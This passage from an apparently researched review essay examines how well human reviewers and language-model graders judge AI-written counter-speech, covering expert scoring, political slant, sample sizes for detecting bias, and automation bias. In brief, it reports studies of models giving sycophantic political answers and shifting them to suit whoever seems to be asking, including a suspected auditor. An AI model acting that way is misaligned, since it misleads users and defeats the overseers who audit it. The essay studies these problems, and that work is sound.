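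Editing improved the replies on average, but it is hard to be sure that it improved any given reply. Six graduate volunteers compared machine-written drafts with their edited versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the edited version 68% of the time for following the guidelines, 64% for being precise and complete, and 63% for sounding natural, and favoured the draft in about a third of the judgements. The test covered only the 78 most heavily edited replies, where the difference should have been easiest to see, yet the volunteers often disagreed with one another (kappa of 0.21).

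The guidelines mattered at least as much as the editing. In a further test, 37 people recruited online rated the edited replies on a five-point scale. Replies written to the fact-checkers' code averaged 3.4 for challenging the false claim but only 2.0 for promoting empathy. Those written to the charities' guidelines averaged 2.4 and 3.0, and those written to the mixed guidelines did well on both, averaging 3.5 and 2.9. More worryingly, in an earlier pilot with five volunteers, when a charity-style reply challenged the stereotype but ignored the false claim, participants concluded that the claim must be true. An expert had approved each of those replies, correctly applying the charities' guidelines.

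### Helping people write their own replies

All of these experiments give the reviewer a finished draft. *CounterQuill* (Ding, Ping and colleagues, 2024) instead has the person think first and the model help afterwards. The tool starts with a short lesson and quizzes on hate speech and counter-speech. The user then identifies whom a hateful post targets and what it assumes about them, and brainstorms ways to answer. The user and the model write together only in the last step, with the model suggesting changes in grammar and tone.

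CounterQuill's design drew on a survey of 458 people. Some saw potential in using tools like ChatGPT for counter-speech, but others worried that the result would not be authentic or express what they wanted to say. The researchers then had 20 people write with both CounterQuill and ChatGPT, half starting with each. Participants found CounterQuill more empowering and were more willing to post what they wrote with it. People who put in more time and effort felt more strongly that the reply was theirs and were more likely to say they would post it.

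This approach partly meets the matplotlib maintainers' standard for code, which requires people to be able to explain what they submit. A user who has worked out what a post assumes and chosen how to answer it can probably explain why the reply fits.

However, feeling that a reply is one's own doesn't make it accurate, and it could make the writer slower to discard it. The comparison was small, and participants mainly reported their confidence, sense of ownership and willingness to post. The method is also slow by design, so it suits a volunteer who wants to answer a few posts well but would be of little use for publishing 300 replies a day.

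### Asking experts for a score

Records of editing show what one reviewer did with a draft, but not whether another reviewer would have done the same. To find that out, researchers ask several people to score the same replies. *CSEval* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of such scores, covering 7,926 replies to about 2,200 hateful posts. Five systems, ranging from small older models to GPT-4, wrote the replies, and five experts scored them. All the experts had published papers or completed a thesis on hate speech or counter-speech. All were 30 or younger, and four were men.

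They scored each reply on the four qualities that Alali and colleagues later borrowed:

- Relevance, from 1 to 5, is how well the reply addresses the subject of the post.
- Coherence, from 1 to 5, is whether it makes specific, logical arguments against the prejudice in the post.
- Aggressiveness, from 1 to 5, is how confrontational it is, and lower is better.
- Suitableness, from 1 to 3, is whether it could go out unedited.

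A reply can score high on one measure and low on another. One post claimed that Black people were in the country illegally, couldn't work and needed financial support. GPT-3.5's reply included figures of speech about evidence and diversity, but it also argued that legal status depends on individual circumstances and that many Black people work. The experts gave it 4.6 for relevance and the full 3.0 for suitableness. An older system wrote a gentle paragraph about empathy and shared humanity that barely addressed the claims. A reviewer who checked only for rudeness would have approved it, but the experts gave it 4.8 for coherence, 1.4 for relevance and 1.5 for suitableness. A third reply made some fair points but called the post "blatantly racist and ignorant", and the experts gave it the lowest suitableness score.

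Hengle and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works with any number of judges, to measure how far the experts agreed. In the first round, three experts scored the same 500 replies, and alpha averaged 0.47 across the four qualities. The experts then reviewed the replies where one person's score differed from the others' by more than two points. During this review, they could see each other's scores and discussed disputed cases. On a new sample of 1,000 replies, alpha rose to 0.68.

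The improvement suggests that discussion can give a team of approvers a common standard, but it doesn't show that the standard is right. People who talk until they agree may be learning the group's habits, and Hengle and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the others' scores could pull everyone towards the average. After that, each expert scored a different set alone, so most of the replies have only one expert's score. The experts still disagreed most about suitableness, the quality that matters most to an approver.

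### How strict would a strict approver be?

*CSEval* also contains replies labelled as human-written, which are a useful benchmark for an approval rule. Of the 1,386 replies that Alali and colleagues used, half had the lowest suitableness score, 542 had a 2, and only 151 (11%) had the top score of 3.

Hengle and colleagues chose a three-point scale because the question is nearly a yes or no. Few top marks are therefore more notable here than on a five-point scale, where raters often save the extremes for exceptional cases. If only a 3 means yes, an approver as strict as these experts would reject 89% of the replies that people had written. An approver who also accepted a 2 would reject half. The stricter rule would hold AI-written replies to a standard that human writers rarely meet, and it would leave very little to publish unless the approver was allowed to edit.

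The 11% may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the experts gave 95% of the replies in the same set a 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, and gave none a 5 for coherence or relevance. Yet one of the human-written replies that Hengle and colleagues print as an example has 5.0 for both. Either the experts were unusually harsh on most human writing, or some of the released scores do not follow the scale as described. Second, some of the replies labelled "human-written" may be edited machine text. Alali and colleagues traced 323 of the hateful posts to the collection that Fanton and colleagues built, where most of the replies started as GPT-2 drafts, and the replies may have come from there too.

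Despite these doubts, "fit to publish without editing" is a demanding standard that experts disagree about, and a small change in it can raise the rejection rate from half to nine in ten. An organisation's promise of human approval therefore means very little unless it also states the standard its reviewers apply.

### Language models as substitute graders

Expert scores are slow to collect, so researchers have tried to replace the experts with language models. In an early test, Jones, Mo and colleagues (2024, *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*) had models score replies on five qualities taken from charity guidelines, and reported strong alignment with human scores. But the test covered only 180 replies and included no expert scores, as Hengle and colleagues pointed out.

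On their own larger collection, Hengle and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked replies somewhat as the experts did. They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two judges put the replies in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. For suitableness, GPT-4 reached 0.41 with simple instructions. The researchers then had it draft detailed scoring steps, kept the steps that produced scores best matching a sample of the experts' scores, and had it revise them using the replies where it differed most from the experts. That raised the correlation to 0.57. Two freely downloadable models reached 0.28 and 0.36 with the same method. The calibrated grader predicts these five experts' scores better, but it also adopts any blind spots they share.

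A grader that ranks replies well can still approve the wrong ones, because approval depends on a cut-off score. If a model scores every reply one point higher than an expert would, their rankings are identical, but the model will approve some replies that the expert would reject. Alali and colleagues therefore used kappa, which measures whether the scores themselves match. They tested their 12 models with three styles of instruction on each of the four qualities, for a total of 144 combinations.

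| Task | Best kappa with the experts | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring single replies | 0.19 | Coherence |
| Choosing the better of two replies to one post | 0.25 | Coherence |
| Same choice, worked out from the model's single scores | 0.35 | Coherence |

For the last row, the researchers took the scores a model had already given two replies and counted the higher-scoring one as its choice. This removes any constant difference in strictness, which may be why the result is better. Qwen 2.5 72B achieved all three of the best results, but its 0.35 is still only fair agreement, and most combinations did much worse. Giving the models examples or detailed criteria brought no consistent improvement. On suitableness, the models did no better at choosing between two replies to the same post than at scoring single ones, and none beat chance.

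The models agreed with one another much more than with the experts. Alali and colleagues compared OLMo 2 32B, one of the better performers, with the other 11. When choosing between two replies to one post, it agreed more with another model than with the experts in 109 of 132 comparisons. Its highest kappa with another model was 0.76, for coherence. The gap was widest for suitableness, where its kappa reached 0.75 with another model while its agreement with the experts was about zero.

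*Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), a study of counter-speech in several languages, used three small models to grade replies. Two of them were also used in the experiments they graded, so the researchers added a different model and compared the graders' scores. They judged the agreement good overall. Comparing scores can reveal a model that grades erratically, or one that favours its own writing when the others don't, but it can't reveal a preference that all three share.

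Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose two judges each pick the better of two replies 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of the pairs. That is less than the 80% on which each agrees with the correct answer. In general, if each judge is right with probability *a*, and *a* is at least one half, they agree with probability

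*a*² + (1 − *a*)²,

which is never more than *a*. So when two judges agree with each other far more than either agrees with the answer key, they must be departing from the key in the same way. Two models that both preferred the longer reply, for example, would agree perfectly whether or not longer replies were better. Models trained on much the same text, and rewarded for much the same polite style, could easily share a habit like that.

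The same pattern would appear if the models were right and the experts' scores were poor. That is a real possibility for suitableness, because the experts disagreed so much and so many of the scores came from one person. GPT-4 could not have predicted suitableness as well as it did if the scores were pure noise. But that test used replies by five systems of very different quality, and good replies are easier to tell from bad ones there than among replies written by people. The models' disagreement with these experts is therefore only moderate evidence that the models are wrong, though their agreement with one another is no evidence that they are right.

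The test also leaves out the models most likely to do well. Alali and colleagues used no model newer than early 2025, and they excluded closed commercial models because other researchers could not reliably repeat the results. They also restricted each model to giving its final score or choice, so none could reason through a reply first. Much stronger models now exist, and GPT-4's lead over the downloadable models on the same collection suggests that capability helps. The figure of 0.19 therefore does not establish the limit of what a machine grader can do. An organisation that wants to use a newer model would still need to test it against its own reviewers, on the decision it will make.

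Alali and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which people concentrate on the replies that the models disagree about. That would save labour, and those replies probably deserve a closer look. But if the models all miss the same kind of problem, they will all approve the replies that contain it, and no person would see them. Also sending reviewers a random sample of the replies that the models agree on would at least show how often this happens.

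### Whether a reply's politics fit the mandate

None of these scales measures whether the political values in a reply fit the mandate of the organisation publishing it. Hengle and colleagues list stance (whether the reply opposes the hateful post) among the qualities they did not score separately. Their definition of suitableness includes a reply's overall stance, and elsewhere they describe suitableness as fit with social norms, but they don't specify whose norms. Two experts could give the same reply a 1 and a 3 because they disagree about its politics, and a reader could not tell that from the scores.

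Martone and colleagues came closest to having reviewers judge partisanship. They instructed the model to avoid political partisanship in its fact-checking drafts, and volunteers then compared drafts with edited versions and judged which followed the guidelines better. But the volunteers made a single judgement about all the guidelines, including those on evidence and precise language, so they could have preferred a partisan reply because it had better sources.

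One reply to a post that blames immigrants for low wages might argue that immigrants help businesses grow and that heavy regulation holds pay down. Another might argue that employers hold pay down and that stronger unions would raise it. Both could be relevant, coherent, courteous and ready to post, and so get identical scores on all four *CSEval* scales. A free-market think tank might publish the first and a trade union the second, while a non-partisan fact-checker should reject both. These experiments don't measure how often a reviewer would reject such replies.

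## How well people judge political slant

The best evidence on how people judge slant in AI-written text comes from chatbots' answers to political questions. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 language models on 30 topics. On average, their 180,126 judgements showed a clear lean in most of the models. Someone approving an AI-written reply has a harder job, because they read one draft on their own, usually with nothing to compare it with, and have to notice a lean that may be obvious only when thousands of people's judgements are averaged.

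### The perceived-slant study

Other researchers had tested models with political quizzes. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Hall's team wanted questions closer to what ordinary users ask, and added some that respondents suggested. The questions covered school vouchers, birthright citizenship, transgender rights, and whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. People can accept the same facts about the death penalty and still disagree about abolishing it, so the models' answers could not be marked right or wrong.

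Respondents saw anonymised answers in pairs, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias. The researchers averaged these judgements to score each model. That works out to exactly 18 judgements per person and about 250 for every combination of model and topic.

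One answer from an Alibaba model supported abolishing the death penalty on the grounds that an execution rules out a second chance. It did not mention victims' families or whether the penalty deters crime, and respondents judged it left-leaning. Nothing in it was rude or obviously false, so readers had to notice what was missing to see the slant. Omissions are easier to notice when a second answer is shown for comparison.

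On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant and Google's the smallest. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that when the team repeated the exercise in late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five major models. Party therefore affected how much slant people saw, but Democrats still saw slant toward their own side.

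The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. Neutral answers used more words like "balance", "careful" and "complex". Respondents saw less slant in them, rated them as higher quality and trusted them more. Perceived slant fell most among Republicans. One added instruction may therefore remove more slant than a reviewer reading every draft would. But Grimmer told Fox Business that although the models could write more neutrally when asked, they could not judge slant as the respondents did.

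### What one reviewer would notice

OpenAI's o3 model had an average score of −0.17, where a negative number means a lean towards the Democrats. If each judgement counts as −1 for a left slant, 0 for none and +1 for a right slant, the share of people who saw a left slant was 17 percentage points larger than the share who saw a right slant. The share who saw a left slant could be as low as 17%, if everyone else saw none, or as high as 58.5%, if everyone else saw a right slant. A reviewer picked at random would therefore report the left slant between 17% and 58.5% of the time.

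The average would still be reliable. With 250 independent judgements, the margin of error is at most about 0.12, so a score of −0.17 is clearly below zero. Averaging cancels out errors that people make in different directions, but a single reviewer's judgement doesn't get this correction.

Averaging doesn't cancel errors that most people share, and the result depends on who is asked. A sample with more Republicans would have reported more slant in the same answers. Hall says contested political questions have no ground truth, so the scores measure how answers look to Americans. The scores are useful to a company that wants the public to trust its chatbot, but an organisation can't use them to determine whether a reviewer who disagrees with the average is wrong.

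Individual judgement looks weak in other experiments too. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, people comparing two models called a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. Some of those ties presumably meant that both models were fine. But many people may have no firm opinion about such a vague quality, and political balance is similarly vague.

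### Side by side, and one at a time

Two experiments on news headlines help show how much comparison matters. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini soften ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, for conservative readers. In the first experiment, the model could only swap emotive words for milder ones. In "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", it changed only "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission".

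When 100 conservatives saw both versions of each headline side by side, they rated the softened ones slightly less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 against 63.1. In the main experiment, 176 Republicans saw only one version of each headline. They rated the softened headlines 0.09 points less biased on a scale from 0 to 6, a difference that could easily be chance, and trusted them no more than the originals.

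The first difference was under 4% of the scale, and the margin of error in the main experiment extends to almost the same size, so the results don't prove that the side-by-side readers saw something the others couldn't. The more cautious reading is that a small slant shows up reliably when people can compare two versions and is hard to distinguish from random variation when they can't. Most approvers see only one version. Showing them a second draft that argues the point differently would be easy, though it would double their reading.

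The second experiment let the model change the framing as well as the words. It rewrote the same headline to say that Trump's stance was "viewed as permitting discrimination". This time, conservatives who saw one version rated the reframed headlines 0.34 points less biased and 0.37 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale. Liberals saw no more bias against their own side than before and also trusted the new versions slightly more.

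A reader judging alone can therefore detect a large enough change in slant. But the comparison averages over many readers, and an effect of a third of a point wouldn't let anyone sort individual headlines correctly. Feroz and Kunst also cite an experiment in which a model played a partisan, and participants identified its intended party only 46% of the time.

### When people agree about stance

People who label texts for research can agree far more closely than the experts who scored counter-speech for suitableness did. For *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers labelled 500 texts that models had written about political issues. Each text got one of six labels: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, or a refusal to write. The two disagreed on 14 texts, or 2.8%. Given how often each label appeared, they would have agreed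 on about 19% of the texts by chance, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.97.

The coders' task was much easier than an approver's. They worked on the same project, knew which issue each text was about, and only had to say whether the text was for or against it. Many of the texts had an obvious position. An essay that mentions only the good side of capitalism is easier to label than a reply that corrects a false statistic and then adds one carefully chosen fact.

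Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, list four ways in which an answer can favour one side:

- It treats one position as the only defensible one.
- It uses loaded contrasts, or hedges one side's claims more than the other's.
- It leaves out one side's facts or arguments.
- It makes moral judgements that go beyond the evidence.

A reviewer can find the first and last of these by reading the reply closely. Uneven hedging is harder to spot, and finding an omission takes knowledge of the subject. Asking reviewers about each of the four separately would probably produce better agreement than asking whether a reply is biased. Nobody seems to have tested this on counter-speech, and agreement on a checklist still wouldn't settle which omissions matter.

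### Mistaking agreement for objectivity

Reviewers also have political views. Psychologists have known since the 1980s about the hostile media effect, in which partisans see balanced coverage as biased against their side. Feroz and Kunst describe it as robust across topics, media and countries. A partisan reviewer may therefore reject a balanced reply as hostile, and may accept a reply that leans their way as balanced.

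The perceived-slant study lends partial support. Democrats saw less left slant than Republicans did in the same answers, and each party rated the quality of answers that leaned its own way higher than the other party did. Hall emphasises the more hopeful finding that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers they judged unslanted. But if respondents rated slant and quality together, some may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it.

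Experiments with chatbots offer similar but less direct evidence. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave average trust scores of 5.49 to a balanced chatbot, 5.17 to one that reinforced their views, and 4.56 to one that opposed them. They tended to praise the opposing chatbot for its reasoning and logical arguments, even though they trusted it least. They described the other two as friendly, responsive and knowledgeable. Trust differs from perceived objectivity, but a reviewer who trusts a draft has less reason to check it.

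*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) looked more directly at perceived objectivity. The researchers searched participants' comments for remarks that an AI adviser had been neutral, fair or unbiased. One participant called the AI's response "both validating and eye opening" and credited it with an objective perspective, evidently seeing no conflict between the two. The researchers treated this analysis as exploratory because it missed people who felt the same way but didn't mention it.

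Politeness can also make a stance harder to recognize. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot and then said whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. Most answered correctly, but participants were less accurate when the chatbot disagreed, particularly when it was supposed to be on their own political side. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's respectful tone may have softened the disagreement. Good counter-speech is usually respectful too, so its reviewers may have the same difficulty.

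The evidence suggests that people see less slant in views they share and that a courteous tone makes slant harder to see, but most people still notice some slant in both cases. Pairing reviewers from different parties should help, and AI-written Community Notes use a similar approach. A single reviewer has no one from another party to check their judgment, and reading hundreds of drafts may also shift their own opinions.

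### A lean that no single reply reveals

A system's output can lean one way because of which posts it answers, as in the earlier example of 900 replies to one side and 100 to the other. It can also lean because of what the replies add. Suppose an organisation answers false posts about rent control, and every reply corrects the error and then adds one true sentence of context. That sentence sometimes helps the case for rent control and sometimes the case against it. The organisation's rules allow either, so the reviewer approves every reply, even though the added sentences favour the same side in 60% of them.

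If 60% of a system's replies favour one side, a reviewer who reads 50 of them would expect to see about 30 that favour that side and 20 that favour the other. An even-handed system would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in five by chance. The split has to reach 33 to 17 to meet the usual 5% threshold, which limits the chance of wrongly flagging an even-handed system to one in 20. A system with a 60% lean produces such a split only about 24% of the time, so a reviewer who counted every reply correctly would still miss the lean in roughly three samples out of four.

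The number of replies needed for an 80% chance of detecting the lean is approximately

*n* = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)²,

where *p* is the share of replies favouring one side. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a 60% lean, *n* is about 194. A 70% lean needs only about 47 replies, but a 55% lean needs about 783.

A 55% lean is realistic. In a *Washington Post* test of six leading models in June 2026, about 40% of the answers from xAI's Grok gave only left-leaning arguments, 33% gave only right-leaning ones and 27% gave both, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok* (2026). So about 55% of its one-sided answers leaned left. Someone who read a few dozen of them could easily conclude that Grok was even-handed or leaned right. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had few one-sided answers to count because it gave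 both perspectives in 93% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

Röttger and colleagues measured slant with far larger samples, giving each model 1,000 differently worded requests to write about each issue. They tested GPT-4o mini, the model that wrote the drafts edited by experts in Martone and colleagues' study. On 180 of 212 issues, at least half of its texts took the same position, and on 111 of those issues that position was for or against rather than neutral. On the death penalty, the share of texts in favour minus the share against was about −0.5 for all the models compared, while the equivalent figure for Democratic voters was −0.04. A reviewer approving a single essay against the death penalty would have had no reason to object to it.

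The calculation of 194 also assumes that the reviewer labels every reply correctly. If the reviewer gets the side wrong 20% of the time in both directions, the 60–40 split looks like 56–44, and the sample has to grow to about 543. Partisan errors are worse, because a larger sample doesn't fix them. For example, 60 of 100 replies might favour the reviewer's own side and 40 the other. If the reviewer notices all 40 but mistakes half of the 60 for neutral, they will count 40 against 30 and report that the system leans against their side.

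Approval can even create the slant. Suppose the drafts are evenly split, and a reviewer rejects 10% of those that favour their own side and 40% of those that favour the other. Out of 100 drafts, 45 on the reviewer's side and 30 on the other survive, a 60–40 split. The reviewer could probably give a decent reason for each rejection. A detection rate would not show this bias unless someone calculated it separately for each side.

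An organisation can measure political lean with little effort if it keeps a shared record of the replies its reviewers read. If 60% of replies lean one way, ten reviewers who each read 50 will mostly see nothing unusual, but their combined 500 would reveal the lean more than 99% of the time. An account that posts 300 replies a day would produce enough to detect a lean of that size in one day. The organisation should also break the record down by topic, because strong leans in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* compares 31 models with legislators, judges and voters, and finds that the models' small overall lean is the net result of extreme views on particular subjects.

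It should also be broken down by who wrote the original post. Fu and colleagues tested 13 models and found that their answers to the same political dilemma shifted when the user stated an opinion or a political identity. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) likewise argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that models adapt their political answers to whoever seems to be asking. A counter-speech system that behaved this way might answer one side's posts firmly and the other side's gently, or it might soften its replies to everyone. A sample of replies to only one party's supporters would not show which.

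A language model could do some of the counting. The best of the 13 models that Röttger and colleagues tried as labellers almost never mistook a text in favour of something for one against it. Models have had more trouble with subtler slant. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified only 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. When Feroz and Kunst used models to simulate their human readers, the simulated conservatives saw nearly three times as much improvement in the reframed headlines as the real ones did. Newer models may well do better, but people from both sides should check a sample of the labels.

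### Should counter-speech be neutral?

Slant counts as a fault in all these measurements, but it isn't obviously one in counter-speech, because a reply to a hateful post is supposed to take a side.

The case for neutrality is partly practical. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The conversation changed people's minds less if they had first read a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. If readers come to see an account as partisan, its corrections will probably work less well on the people who most need them. Neutrality also matters in principle, because a fact-checker, public body or platform speaks to people of every party, who have reason to object if it uses corrections to promote one side's policies. Hall argues that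 when evidence is mixed or values compete, a model should lay out the main perspectives and be open about the uncertainty.

The opposing view is that neutrality towards hate is a failure. Hall gives the example of Google's Gemini, which was asked in 2024 whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more and replied that it was up to each person to decide. The neutrality prompt made answers more popular by adding phrases like "careful consideration", which would be appalling in a reply to a post calling for the murder of Jews. Röttger and colleagues also note a near-universal consensus that models should not promote racism or domestic violence, and identify 25 of their 212 issues, on crime and hateful ideology, where people may want a consistently negative stance.

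Neutral wording can also make a text less accurate. Raters judged that a factual claim had changed 38% of the time when Feroz and Kunst's model reframed the headlines, compared with 24% for the word swaps. Changing "is" to "viewed as" presents a disputed opinion more fairly but weakens a well-established correction. Neutrality may also favour the status quo, as Harrison points out, and people campaigning against the status quo probably wouldn't consider that neutral.

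The most workable approach is to reject the attack firmly and stay neutral on the policy. If a post calls immigrants parasites and blames them for low wages, a reply could reject the insult and correct any false figures without taking a position on how many immigrants the country should admit. Martone and colleagues' fact-checker did something like this by deleting the sentence about immigrants' contributions.

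It is hard to decide where an attack ends and a policy opinion begins. Some readers would see a post about transgender athletes as an attack on a minority, and others as an ordinary opinion about sport. A reviewer's politics will affect that decision more than they affect the decision to remove an insult. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that developers align models to goals that themselves lean left. If that is right, even a reply that appeals only to fairness and avoiding harm will look partisan to some readers, and careful wording won't fully prevent this.

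Even-handedness is a better standard than neutrality for counter-speech. To apply it, a reviewer can ask whether they would approve the same reply if the parties or groups were swapped. Replies can still condemn a post strongly, as long as equally hateful posts from either side get the same treatment. If 70% of the posts that break the organisation's rules come from one side, about 70% of the replies should oppose that side, and a 50–50 split would be evidence of slant. To check for slant, the organisation would therefore have to compare its replies with all the posts that qualified for one, including those it never answered.

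## Whether reviewers correct the machine or defer to it

A reviewer who could recognise a bad reply may still approve it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, and someone who reads many drafts from a mostly reliable system is likely to be prone to it. Some people show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject advice because a machine gave it. Nobody seems to have run a large experiment on either tendency among people approving counter-speech, so the evidence comes from studies of people doing other work with AI.

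Deference can do a lot of damage without anyone noticing. In the earlier example of 10,000 drafts, reviewers stopped 80% of the bad replies and 10% of the good ones. Suppose they start approving half of the drafts unread. Both rates halve, so 120 bad replies get through instead of 40, and the share of published replies that are bad rises from 0.45% to about 1.3%. The reviewers also work faster and reject fewer good replies, so their manager may well think they have improved.

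### When a correction takes extra effort

For *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a website for paid studies. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark incorrect figures as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the correct ones.

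The people who had to type a correction flagged fewer of the wrong figures, but also fewer of the right ones, so their accuracy was no lower. It was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. Beck and colleagues think people made fewer corrections to save themselves work. That is probably correct, but the extra work also seems to have stopped people from flagging figures on a hunch.

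Whether that trade is worth making depends on how common and how harmful the errors are. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong. If only 2% of drafts are bad, a lower false-rejection rate saves far more good replies, but the extra bad drafts that reviewers miss could include something like FactFinderAI's denial of a family's murder.

Counter-speech tools can easily create the same imbalance, because approving a draft takes one click while rejecting it may mean writing a reason or a new reply. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the machine's output and another correct what the first group flags.

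About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics and time spent, but some other trait may still explain it, since attitudes cannot be assigned at random. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. An organisation that recruits reviewers without asking about their attitudes may therefore get fairly trusting ones, especially if it recruits from the team that built the system.

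Some of what looks like deference in this experiment was probably a lack of knowledge. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Beck and colleagues also had no group that worked without suggestions, so they can't say how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused. The task is much more like checking a statistic in a reply than judging whether the reply's stance fits a charity's mandate.

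### When the machine is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied people judging a system they knew was usually, but not always, right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, in this case the belief that the machine is probably right.

In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants chose one, questioned a chatbot and then chose again. Half of them also read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation.

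The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Before seeing any AI output | 55% |
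| After questioning the AI | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and questioning the AI | 73% |
| **Second experiment** | |
| AI's answer and own research | 74% |
| AI's answer, own research and AI's list | 73% |
| Own research only (10 people) | 73% |
| **AI alone, in both experiments** | 75% |

Neither procedure produced a clear gain in overall accuracy. A participant who accepted every AI answer would have scored 75%, slightly more than the average in any group, so deference was a sensible strategy for scoring well. The incentive to defer is even stronger in counter-speech. If 98% of drafts are fine, a reviewer who approves everything is right 98% of the time but stops none of the bad ones. An organisation that judges its reviewers by overall accuracy would therefore reward them for approving everything.

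More worryingly, participants in the second experiment became more confident in the AI's answer after researching the question, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any claim in the answer as support for its conclusion. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a reply about migrants and public finances by confirming that the cited study exists and has the right date, then approving a conclusion that the study doesn't support.

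The ten people who worked without AI did about as well on average as the others, but their scores varied far more. The two best got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answers, and the two worst got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the AI's answers may have moved everyone's accuracy closer to the AI's and led them to repeat its mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research consistent with this, in which people's errors were more systematic when they started from a machine's suggestions and more random when they worked alone. Shared mistakes would weaken the protection from a second reviewer. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad replies independently, only 4% get past both, but if the AI's draft leads both to miss the same replies, 20% still get through.

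These questions had definite answers and were designed to be too hard for non-experts. Participants also spent far longer on each question than most approvers could spend, since even Martone and colleagues' experts averaged eight minutes per reply.

### When the reviewer and the machine both have preferences

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing whether reviewers with opinions overrule a machine that leans the other way. The researchers, working for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or a loan.

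The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if the people they picked had done well. Each professional chose from 12 pairs. Some chose unaided, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The bias was also visible on screen. A sample screen in the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, has a double plus beside "male" and a double minus beside "female".

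Without AI advice, the professionals favoured women. That preference disappeared when they used the neutral AI. When they used the biased AI, they favoured men, and its advice also pushed their choices against Italians. They followed the biased advice as readily as the neutral advice.

The professionals' own preferences and the AI's bias both influenced their choices, and the two effects added together. Before choosing, each professional had said which kinds of applicant they favoured, and these stated preferences predicted their choices equally well with the biased AI, the neutral AI or no AI. A preference for women would therefore have offset some of the AI's bias towards men, while a preference for men would have reinforced it.

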